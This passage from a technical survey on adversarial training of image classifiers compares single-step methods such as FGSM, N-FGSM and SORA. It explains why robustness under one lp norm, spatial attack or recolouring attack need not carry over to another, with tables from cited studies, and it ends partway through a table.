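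If a larger part of CIFAR-100 behaves like this, that would help explain both its lower robust accuracy and its larger loss of clean accuracy. But low confidence can itself result from the number of images or classes. A network may be unsure about an image because it has seen too few like it, or because another class looks almost the same. The experiments with difficult images all used CIFAR-10, so we can't tell from them how common such images are in CIFAR-100.

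### A nine-class dataset on which N-FGSM fails

PathMNIST, the set of bowel-tissue images, has nine classes and about 90,000 training images. It has fewer classes than CIFAR-10 and about twice as many images per class, so if class count and images per class decided the outcome, single-step training should do well on it. Teymourian and colleagues compared PathMNIST with ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 8/255. AAER is a single-step method that penalises adversarial examples whose loss is lower than the clean image's.

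| Method | PathMNIST clean, % | PathMNIST AutoAttack, % | ImageNet-100 clean, % | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

The number of classes doesn't determine whether a single-step method works. N-FGSM kept 74.9% clean accuracy on PathMNIST but had almost no robustness. On ImageNet-100, which has eleven times as many classes, it was only three points less robust than SORA.

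The failure on PathMNIST also differs in kind from the low scores on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM comes within about two points of PGD training with weight averaging, so a stronger training attack would add little. On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.5% with the same images and budget, so much more robustness was possible. N-FGSM had lost nearly all of its robustness, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

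Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty on PathMNIST to finer textures, classes that are closer together than CIFAR-10's, and unequal class sizes. Close classes may therefore be a cause on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-100. They did not vary these properties one at a time, so their results can't show which matters most. The immediate problem seems to be curvature, since SORA kept adjusting its step size on PathMNIST but hardly needed to on CIFAR-10.

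The comparison favours SORA somewhat, because its developers chose two of its settings on PathMNIST and used the best published settings for the other methods. They also searched for better settings for those methods, but for some they found none that worked well on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that worked there caused a significant drop on datasets such as CIFAR-10. ELLE and MultiGrad stayed robust on PathMNIST but needed substantially more computation or memory.

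## Why robustness in one norm need not carry over to another

The comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used l∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, the same limit used in training. This limit allows an attacker to change every colour value a little, but not to change a few values by a lot. FGSM training includes no images altered in the second way, so any robustness to them must be a side effect.

### Three regions around one image

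An image with 3,072 colour values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and each norm limit encloses a region around that point. The l∞ region is a cube, the l2 region is a ball, and the l1 region is a diamond shape with its tips on the axes. The usual CIFAR budgets are 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2. For l1, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, use 12 and describe it as common. An attack can spread each budget over the whole image or put as much as possible on one colour value:

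| Budget | Change to each value when spread evenly | Largest change to a single value |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 127.5/255 |
| l1, 12 | 1/255 | 255/255 |

Changing every value by 8/255, the full l∞ budget, gives an l2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is 3.5 times the l2 budget. Its l1 size is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96, which is eight times the l1 budget. A change of 0.5 to a single colour value stays within the l2 budget but is about 16 times the l∞ budget. An l1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three values. Therefore, none of the three regions allowed by these budgets contains another.

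Plain FGSM trains only on points at or near the corners of the cube, well outside the l1 and l2 regions. With a random start, it also trains on points inside the cube, but no value changes by more than 8/255. Even N-FGSM, which goes outside the cube, changes a value by at most 24/255, far less than the l2 limit allows for a single value.

Attacks in different norms also tend to find different adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, ran l1 and l∞ attacks on normally trained networks for four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 2 for l1 and 2/255 for l∞. No adversarial example from either attack fell within the other norm's limit.

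The regions do overlap near the original image, so robustness in one norm always guarantees a little in the others. The guaranteed budget is the radius of the largest region of the other shape that fits inside. On CIFAR images it is usually too small to be useful:

| A network robust to | is robust in l∞ to | in l2 to | in l1 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
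| l1, 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

An l∞ guarantee at the standard budget thus covers only a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget and about a four-hundredth of the usual l1 budget. Robustness at larger l2 or l1 budgets depends on the network.

### The best single step in each norm

The best step also depends on the norm. As in the derivation of FGSM, it is the change δ that maximizes g·δ within the budget ε, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

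| Limit on δ | Best step | Predicted gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | ε·sign(g) | ε times the sum of all \|gᵢ\| |
| l2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | ε·‖g‖₂ |
| l1 | ε·sign(gᵢ) on the value with the largest \|gᵢ\|, zero elsewhere | ε times the largest \|gᵢ\| |

Under an l2 limit, changing one value leaves less room to change the others, and the best step changes each value in proportion to its gradient. An l1 limit restricts the sum of the absolute changes, so the attack should change only the value with the largest absolute gradient. For the earlier example with g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best steps are (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) for l∞, about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) for l2, and (0.1, 0, 0) for l1. The predicted gains are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.30.

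FGSM training therefore reduces the sum of the absolute gradients, which doesn't depend on how evenly the gradient is distributed. Suppose the sum is 1 and the loss is linear. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 raises the loss by 0.031 whether the gradient is the same for all 3,072 colour values or concentrated on one. An l1 attack with a budget of 12 raises the loss by only 0.004 if the gradient is even. If the gradient is concentrated, the attack can move the one sensitive value across its whole range and raise the loss by up to 1, about 250 times as much. So a network can do well in FGSM training and still be very sensitive to a few colour values.

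The l1 step is a poor basis for single-step training. It puts the whole budget on one colour value, but that value can change by at most 1, so most of a budget of 12 goes unused. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that it is slow even over many steps, because each step updates only one value. Their own l1 attack moves the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts. During training they randomly choose what share of the values it moves, from 0.5% to 20%, or roughly 15 to 610 colour values on CIFAR-10. When they kept the share fixed, the network overfitted to the attack and did not become robust in general. They also needed 20 steps for l1, compared with ten for l∞.

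*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 and found that the choice strongly affects how many pixel values an attack changes and how smoothly the change varies across the image. Intermediate values of p gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness.

### Equal l∞ distances, unequal l1 distances

A linear classifier shows most clearly how robustness can differ between norms. Suppose two classifiers each take an image with four colour values, all 0.5, multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. A positive sum means one class and a negative sum the other.

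- The even classifier has weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).
- The concentrated classifier has weights (1, 0, 0, 0).

Both output 0.5 on this image, so an attack must lower the output by 0.5 to reach the decision boundary. The smallest change that does so has these sizes:

| Classifier | l∞ distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Concentrated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

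Under an l∞ limit, the attack lowers every value by 0.5, and both outputs fall to zero. Under an l1 limit, lowering the first value by 0.5 is enough to bring the concentrated classifier's output to zero. Each unit of change lowers the even classifier's output by only 0.25, so the attack needs a total change of 2. The even classifier is therefore four times as robust under l1 on this image, but an l∞ test can't show this difference, however strong the attack.

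The general rule uses the dual norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the best first-order attack from Hölder's inequality, which also limits how far a change δ can move a weighted sum:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For every p there is a δ that reaches this limit, so the distance to the boundary in the lp norm is |output| / ‖w‖_q. The dual of l∞ is l1, and l2 is its own dual. The l∞ distance therefore depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both classifiers. The l1 distance depends on the largest absolute weight, which is 1/4 for the even classifier and 1 for the concentrated one.

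The difference grows with the size of the image. For an image with 3,072 colour values, an even classifier with weights of 1/3,072 and an output of 0.5 still has an l∞ distance of 0.5, but its l1 distance is 1,536. The concentrated classifier's l1 distance is still 0.5.

The rule holds exactly for a linear classifier. For a piecewise linear network, the same formula applies with the difference between two class scores in place of the output, but it gives the distance to the boundary only if the linear region containing the image extends that far. Otherwise, the boundary may be closer or farther than the calculated distance.

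### A task in which the norms conflict

The even classifier is at least as robust as the concentrated one in every norm, so that example doesn't force a choice between norms. Tramèr and Boneh give one that does, using the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. In this task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and many weak features that each have mean ηy. The attacker can use either an l∞ perturbation of size up to 2η or an l1 perturbation of size up to 2.

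With the earlier figures for this task, including η = 0.03, the l∞ budget is 0.06. Two simple classifiers fail in opposite ways:

| Classifier uses | Clean, % | Under l∞ attack, % | Under l1 attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Sum of the weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

As before, the l∞ attack reverses the average of every weak feature but not the strong one. An l1 change of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same change applied to the weak features shifts their sum by 2, which is negligible because the sum is typically about 300.

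Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. The proof uses one fixed attack in each norm:

1. The l∞ attack shifts every weak feature by −2ηy, which gives the weak features the distribution they have in the other class.
2. The l1 attack reverses the sign of the strong feature, which gives it the distribution it has in the other class.
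3. A class +1 example after the l∞ attack has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. A class −1 example after the l1 attack has exactly the same distribution.
4. As in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, any answer is right for one of these examples and wrong for the other.

The same holds with the classes exchanged. If a is the probability that the classifier answers +1 when only the strong feature points to +1, and b is the probability when only the weak features do, then

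accuracy under l∞ attack = (1 + a − b)/2

accuracy under l1 attack = (1 + b − a)/2

The two accuracies sum to 100% for these attacks, and stronger attacks can only lower the total. Union accuracy is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. It can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, so it is at most 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

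The theorem requires budgets large enough to fully reverse each kind of feature. If the l1 budget were below 1, an attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only that feature would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also describe other settings of this task in which a classifier can be robust to both norms, but only if it is nonlinear. Even that classifier fails against an attacker who splits the budget between the two norms.

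The task is also much simpler than image classification, as they acknowledge. Its one strong feature is a single number that an l1 attack can overwrite. On a CIFAR image, an l1 budget of 12 can change four of the 1,024 pixels from black to white, and a person could usually still recognise a ship. A classifier robust in both norms therefore probably exists for most photographs. The theorem is better evidence about what networks may learn than about whether such a classifier can exist. If training against l∞ attacks leads a network to rely on a few strong local cues, an l1 attack can target those cues.

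### What robustness to both l1 and l∞ guarantees

Robustness can also carry over to norms that training never used. In their 2019 paper, Croce and Hein ask how much l2 robustness follows when a classifier withstands every l1 change up to ε₁ and every l∞ change up to ε∞. To leave both regions, a change needs at least one value larger than ε∞ and a total larger than ε₁. The shortest such change moves one value by ε∞ and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so its l2 length in d dimensions is

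√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1) )

For CIFAR images with ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the guaranteed l2 radius is 0.218, less than half the usual l2 budget of 0.5. The l1 guarantee alone gives 0.217, so adding the l∞ guarantee hardly increases the radius.

Linear classifiers do much better. The output for a mixture of two changes is the same mixture of their outputs, so if neither change alters the answer, no mixture of them does either. The safe region therefore includes everything on a straight line between a safe l1 change and a safe l∞ change. Mathematicians call this larger region the convex hull. Croce and Hein work out its exact l2 radius, which is approximately

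√(ε₁ · ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

This radius is above the usual l2 budget of 0.5, so a linear classifier that is robust in l1 and l∞ at these budgets is automatically robust in l2 as well. The radius also doesn't depend on the number of colour values, whereas the radius for a general classifier shrinks as images get larger.

The dual-norm rule gives a short way to check this. Let s be the classifier's output on an image. Robustness to l1 changes means the largest absolute weight is at most s/ε₁, and robustness to l∞ changes means the absolute weights add up to at most s/ε∞. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the product of the largest absolute weight and that total, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ s²/(ε₁ε∞). The l2 distance, s/‖w‖₂, is then at least √(ε₁ε∞). For the even classifier in the four-value example, this bound is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, which equals its l2 distance.

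For a deep network, Croce and Hein can prove the larger radius only within the flat piece that contains the image. Their training method therefore adds a penalty that pushes both the edges of these pieces and the decision boundaries away from the training images. With budgets of 2 for l1, 0.1 for l2 and 2/255 for l∞, they could prove that a CIFAR-10 network classified at least 35.4% of test images correctly under every permitted change. No other method in their comparison guaranteed more than 2%. But clean accuracy was only 53.0%, and the budgets were at most a quarter of the usual ones.

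Larger networks may also behave like linear classifiers in this respect, though this has not been proved. Croce and Hein (2021) fine-tuned an l∞-robust ResNet-18 for three epochs with several pairs of budgets that all had the same product, from ε∞ = 16/255 with ε₁ = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 with ε₁ = 24. The formula for linear classifiers therefore predicts the same l2 radius for every pair, while the formula for general classifiers predicts radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured l2 robustness was similar for every pair, which supports the linear prediction.

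This result is of limited help for single-step training because it requires robustness in both l1 and l∞, and FGSM training provides only l∞ robustness. The guarantees also require true robustness, which a collapsed network lacks.

### Bounding the change in a network's features

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a more general bound for any two attack families where one contains the other. Here the source is the smaller family, used in training, and the target is the larger one. For example, the target might be every change within either the l∞ or the l1 limit.

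They divide a network into a part h, which turns an image into a list of features, and a part that turns the features into class scores. The variation of h measures how far an attacker can move the features:

V(h, T) = average over images of [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of the image that the target family T permits. The bound is then

loss under the target − loss under the source ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

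Here σ limits how much the class scores can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the scores. The clean image belongs to both families, so the worst loss in the source family is at least the clean loss. The features of the worst image in the target family differ from the clean features by no more than the measured variation, so its loss exceeds the clean loss by at most ρσ times that variation.

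The bound can be very loose. In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues treat the whole network as h, so σ is 1. For cross-entropy, ρ is √2. If the class scores vary by 2 on average, the bound allows the loss to rise by about 2.8, which is more than the loss of 2.3 for a network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes.

Another problem with using the bound in training is that V(h, T) requires knowing the target attack in advance. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function, which limits the variation under the target attack given only the variation under the source attack. They prove that an expansion function in the form of a straight line through zero exists when h is linear, the attacks are limited by lp norms, and h does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. In that case, lowering the variation under the source also lowers the limit on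 the variation under the target.

The slope of that line can still be steep. Suppose h is a single weighted sum of colour values, and the target adds an l1 budget of 12 to the usual l∞ budget. If the weights are equal, the l1 budget adds nothing to the variation in h. If all the weight is on one colour value near the middle of its range, the l∞ limit lets that value vary over 16 of its 255 steps, and the l1 limit lets it vary over all 255. The variation in h is then 16 times as large, and a rule that covers both cases has to allow for that increase.

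Dai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that deep networks have a useful expansion function, but they have some evidence from ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured the variation of 315 saved networks for each of two source limits, l∞ and l2. In all four pairs of source and target limits they tried, the variation under the target stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. Those tests covered larger budgets and combinations of l∞ and l2, but not l1, where the geometry is less favourable. Dai and colleagues also use the variation under the source as a penalty during training.

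### Rotations, blur and colour shifts

All these norms compare two images one colour value at a time, at fixed positions. Two images that are close in this sense usually look alike, but Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) stress in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images can also look alike when they are far apart. For example, a small rotation or shift can look harmless and still be a very large change in all of these norms.

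Consider a 32-by-32 image whose left half is black and whose right half is white. Shifting it by one pixel changes all 96 colour values in one 32-pixel column by the full range. The l∞ size of this change is 1, about 32 times the usual budget. Its l2 length is √96, or 9.8, about 20 times the budget, and its l1 size is 96, eight times the budget. Real photographs have softer edges, but many of them. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien et al., 2022) reports that when every image in the CIFAR-10 test set was scaled, rotated and shifted, none of the results stayed within the norm limits.

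Raising the l∞ budget enough to cover such shifts would not be sensible, because a limit of 1 would allow any other image to replace the photograph. The straight path from a photograph to its shifted copy also doesn't pass through smaller shifts. Its midpoint is a double exposure, with both versions at half strength. Robustness to small changes in colour values is therefore weak evidence of robustness to small movements.

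Blur also concentrates its changes at edges. If each pixel becomes the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours, flat areas stay the same, but the values beside a black-and-white edge change by 85/255, more than ten times the l∞ budget of 8/255. A colour shift changes the whole image evenly. Brightening every value by 8/255 just fits the budget, while brightening by 20/255 is 2.5 times the budget, although the picture is still easy to recognise. Mild versions of both changes can thus fall within the l∞ budget, while stronger but still harmless ones exceed it.

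Some attack families limit something other than the change in colour values. The rotation and shift attack of Engstrom and colleagues has three parameters, which on CIFAR-10 are an angle of up to 30° and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to three pixels each. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an elastic attack that limits how far each pixel moves and makes neighbouring pixels move in similar directions. It also applies an l∞ limit to the numbers that JPEG compression computes from an image, where changing one number can affect a whole block of pixels.

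Gradient attacks are poor at finding the rotations and shifts that a network handles worst. Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% clean accuracy. An attack with 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy to 62.7%, but taking the worst of ten random transformations lowered it to 20.1%, and trying every combination on a grid of 775 lowered it to 2.8%. The loss has many local maxima as the angle and position change, so a gradient attack often stops at one of them. This rules out simply replacing FGSM with a single gradient step on the angle and position, since even 200 steps were less effective than ten random transformations.

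Robustness to rotations and shifts can also conflict with l∞ robustness. In another version of their artificial task, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails when the attacker moves it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores every position the strong feature could occupy is safe from movement, but an l∞ attack can reverse the weak features it relies on. They prove that the average error under the two attacks is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Movements of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49, so that term may not be negligible.

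An attacker can also rotate a photograph and then add an l∞ perturbation. For linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh show that dividing one budget between two lp norms is no better for the attacker than choosing the better norm for each image, because every such mixture lies in the convex hull of the two regions. Dividing the budget between rotation and l∞ does help the attacker. Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use both budgets in full. In a similar artificial task, they prove that no linear classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy if the strong feature can move to an eighth of all positions, even with unlimited training data.

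## What tests across attack families show

The geometry of the norms explains why robustness to one attack family need not carry over to another, but measuring how much carries over requires tests. In these tests, researchers train a network against one family and attack it with another. For comparison, an ordinary network shows how much accuracy would survive the attack without adversarial training, and a network trained against the second family shows how much robustness was possible. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained with multi-step attacks, so it applies only indirectly to single-step training.

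### Making the attacks comparable

The result depends heavily on the budget of the second attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested CIFAR-10 networks with an l2 budget of 0.5. Eleven of the twelve networks that had trained only against l∞ attacks classified 58% to 70% of the images correctly, which suggests that l∞ robustness carries over to l2 almost completely. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used an l2 budget of 1, and their l∞-trained network reached only 19.2%, which suggests that most of the robustness is lost. The networks differ too, but the doubled budget probably accounts for most of the gap.

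In 2019, Kang and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing each attack at a range of budgets. They used l∞, l2 and l1 attacks and their own elastic and JPEG attacks, each at six or seven budgets, for a total of 32 combinations. The budgets doubled at each step, so the l∞ budgets ran from 1/255 to 32/255. They chose the smallest budget for each attack so that training against it would leave clean accuracy about where ordinary training puts it, and the largest so that it would either lower accuracy substantially in adversarial training or alter the images enough to confuse people.

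A badly chosen range can make an attack look stronger than it is. When Kang and colleagues deliberately cut their ranges so that the strengths no longer matched, the l1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than in the full results. Even with well-matched ranges, doubling the budget may strengthen one attack more than another, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that hold however an attack's strength grows with its budget.

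Laidlaw and colleagues matched budgets by how visible the changes were to people. On a crowdsourcing site, participants saw a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the two were the same. An attack's visibility is the share of pairs that they called different. (They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.) The researchers used about 14,000 answers to group the budgets as small, medium or large, with similar visibility across attacks. This standard is sensible for a defender who worries about changes that people would miss, but it doesn't cover attacks that people can see, such as a sticker on a road sign.

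### Training against l2 and elastic attacks

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using ten attack steps for most families and 30 for the elastic attack. They tested with 50 steps, or 100 for the elastic attack. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes it milder than an attack that can succeed with any wrong class.

Robustness to l2 attacks transferred well to other attacks. The l2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the l∞-trained ones under l∞ attacks, but more accurate under all the other attacks. This held for five pairs of training budgets, so it wasn't due to one favorable pairing.

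Training against elastic attacks at budgets from 4 up to the maximum of 16 generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks but lowered it under every other attack. Adversarial training can therefore make a network less robust to other attack families, which a test at one small budget would not have shown. The measured accuracies under elastic attacks may be too high, because the researchers were not confident that even their longer attack found the worst deformations.

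Laidlaw and colleagues also trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested at budgets of medium visibility. Training with l2 attacks instead of l∞ attacks lowered accuracy under l∞ attacks from 55.7% to 46.1%. It raised accuracy under l2 attacks from 3.7% to 41.0%, under JPEG attacks from 10.8% to 56.6% and under spatial attacks from 4.6% to 22.8%. These results agree with the earlier study. But l2 training also lowered accuracy under a recolouring attack, which the earlier study did not include, from 37.5% to 31.2%, and clean accuracy from 81.7% to 75.3%.

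On CIFAR-10, networks trained against l2 attacks seem to lose more l∞ robustness. Scionis and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks from the same paper, one trained against l∞ attacks and the other against l2 attacks. The l2-trained network was far more accurate under l1 attacks (43.6% versus 4.4%) but 13 points less accurate under l∞ attacks (44.0% versus 57.4%).

The training budgets may explain the difference. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, each l2 budget was about 77% of the Euclidean length of the largest change allowed by the l∞ budget it was paired with. For the usual CIFAR budgets of 0.5 (l2) and 8/255 (l∞), it is 29%. If the two ResNet-18 networks were trained with those budgets, the l2 attack used in training was relatively weak.

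### Spatial and recolouring attacks on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, each against a single attack family. The spatial attack, StAdv, moves pixels short distances, and the recolouring attack, ReColorAdv, shifts an image's colours. They used budgets of 8/255 for l∞ and 1 for l2, and the published budgets for StAdv and ReColorAdv. They ran the l∞ and l2 tests with AutoAttack. The last column gives union accuracy.

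| Trained against | Clean, % | l∞, % | l2, % | Spatial, % | Recolouring, % | All four, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| l∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other. The l∞-trained network reached 54.5% under recolouring, only about ten points below the network trained on recolouring, but the recolouring-trained network reached only 8.5% under l∞ attacks. An l∞ attack can change each colour value separately, while a recolouring changes the whole image in a coordinated way, so it makes sense that l∞ training prepares a network for recolouring better than the reverse.

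Almost no robustness carried over between the l∞ and spatial attacks, as expected from the geometry of small shifts. Under the spatial attack, the l∞-trained network had 4.8% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the spatially trained network. Under the l∞ attack, the spatially trained network had 0.1% accuracy.

Recolouring training lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points, perhaps because photographs naturally vary in colour. Spatial training lowered it by 8.6 points, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss from training on rotations and shifts. Unlike rotations and shifts, StAdv can distort different parts of an image in different ways, which seldom happens in photographs.

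An average over the attacks would hide most of these failures. The l∞-trained network's four robust accuracies average 32%, but its union accuracy is 1.0%.

### Perceptual adversarial training

No lp budget of reasonable size covers all these attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues measured adversarial examples of five types and found that their lp distances from the original photographs varied enormously, even when people found the changes about equally visible. They therefore replaced the norm with a distance that follows human judgement more closely, called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity):

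d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of the outputs of a network's internal layers for the image x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. Two images are close if they produce similar outputs in these layers. With AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, an attack's average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with its visibility in the human study. Even with an untrained network, the distance matched people's judgments better than the l2 norm did.

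Perceptual adversarial training uses the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues with this distance as the limit. For each training image, the attack looks for the altered image x̃ that maximises

L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows as the altered image moves beyond it. A full attack tries several values of λ and ends by moving the image back inside the limit. The training version skips both steps, so training takes about as long as standard adversarial training, but some training images exceed the limit.

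A single-step version as cheap as FGSM would be difficult to build. If J is the matrix of rates at which φ changes with each colour value and g is the gradient of the loss, the best linear step under an LPIPS limit is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

Each step of the perceptual version of PGD makes larger changes in directions that hardly affect φ. Computing the step exactly would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every colour value, so the attack approximates it with an iterative method.

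Laidlaw and colleagues trained two such networks on CIFAR-10. The one trained with distances computed from the classifier's own layers had 82.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% union accuracy on the four attacks in the table. The one trained with distances from AlexNet's layers had 71.6% clean accuracy and 27.8% union accuracy. The AlexNet version had 64.5% accuracy under the spatial attack, higher than the network trained on that attack. Both versions were much less robust under l∞ than the l∞-trained network, which had 49.0% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for the version using the classifier's own layers and 28.7% for the AlexNet version. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the version using the classifier's own layers had 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks. The best network trained against a single standard attack, the l2-trained one, had 12.3%.

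They describe this as robustness to unseen attacks, since the training used none of the attacks in the test. But the perceptual family nearly contains the others. Almost every ImageNet photograph that an l2 or spatial attack could make a network misclassify was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The result is therefore better evidence for training on a broad family than for transfer between unrelated ones. The networks were still weak within that broad family, where the strongest perceptual attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.1% and 9.8%.

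### Thirty defences under four norms

The comparison Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026 covers 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each network and norm. It uses the l1, l2 and l∞ norms, as well as l0, which counts how many values an attack changes, regardless of by how much.

The study uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. These attacks have no fixed budget, so one set of them gives the robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest such changes to five images have lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.3 and 60% at 0.5. The study ranks networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. As with AutoAttack, the results are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

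The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks. The percentages are accuracies at budgets of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. The ranks are based on whole curves and cover all 20 networks.

| Trained against | l0 rank | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ (highest l∞ rank) | 13th | 7.8%, 14th | 62.7%, 16th | 66.7%, 1st |
| l∞ (ResNet-18) | 19th | 4.4%, 16th | 65.3%, 13th | 57.4%, 9th |
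| l2 (ResNet-18) | 5th | 43.6%, 2nd | 77.1%, 1st | 44.0%, 12th |
| l1 | 3rd | 51.7%, 1st | 62.2%, 3rd | 35.7%, 16th |
| l1, l2 and l∞ | 2nd | 40.3%, 3rd | 58.9%, 7th | 36.0%, 15th |
| l0 | 1st | 0.3%, 18th | 7.4%, 18th | 0.0%, 18th |

Training against l∞ attacks also protected networks against l2 attacks at this budget, but barely against l1 attacks. The eleven l∞-trained networks kept between 4% and 15% accuracy under l1. The twelfth network scored 0% under l1, l2 and l∞. It comes from a method that has to reject some inputs, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, but Scionis and colleagues tested every network without a reject option.

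The network trained on all three norms ranked 15th under l∞, behind the eleven l∞-trained networks and three trained only against l2. Training on several norms probably lowers l∞ robustness less than this rank suggests, because the network dates from 2020 and at least some of those above it are newer and trained on extra, computer-generated images. The l1-trained network, which is also newer, did about as well as the three-norm network under l∞ and better under l1 and l2.

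Rankings also change with the budget. At an l2 budget of 0.5, one of the strongest l∞-trained networks beats the network trained on all three norms by 70.3% to 58.9%, but the order reverses at larger budgets. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten l2 budgets, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places.

Two ImageNet networks trained only against l∞ attacks had nearly the same l∞ accuracy but very different accuracy under l1 and l2 attacks. With an l∞ budget of 4/255, the first had 45.3% accuracy and the second 46.1%. With an l1 budget of 40, they had 8.1% and 36.1%, and with an l2 budget of 3, they had 4.8% and 25.6%. These networks are a real counterpart to the concentrated linear classifier and the even one. The second network comes from work on vision transformers, so the type of network may matter, but the training methods also differed.

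Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, gives much smaller losses for ten l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy reportedly fell by 12.3 points on average across several attack families and by 23.5 points under each network's worst one. These figures are not reliable enough to use, because the paper also gives 23.5 points for two other quantities. One is the gap between average and worst-case robustness, which is 11.2 points in its own results. The other is the fall from l∞ to l1 in its best networks. Scionis and colleagues measured a fall of 57 points, from 67.8% to 10.4%, in a network from the same paper as one of those best networks. Talluri's weaker test, an l1 attack from 2018 with budgets of at most 10, may explain part of the difference.

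### Evidence from a single-step network

The ImageNet networks tested by Scionis and colleagues include one from Wong and colleagues' paper on FGSM training with a random start. Its results give direct evidence on how single-step robustness transfers to other attacks. The table compares it with the two l∞-trained networks closest to it in l∞ accuracy.

| ImageNet network | l∞, 4/255, % | l2, 3, % | l1, 40, % |
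|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step (Wong and colleagues) | 27.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
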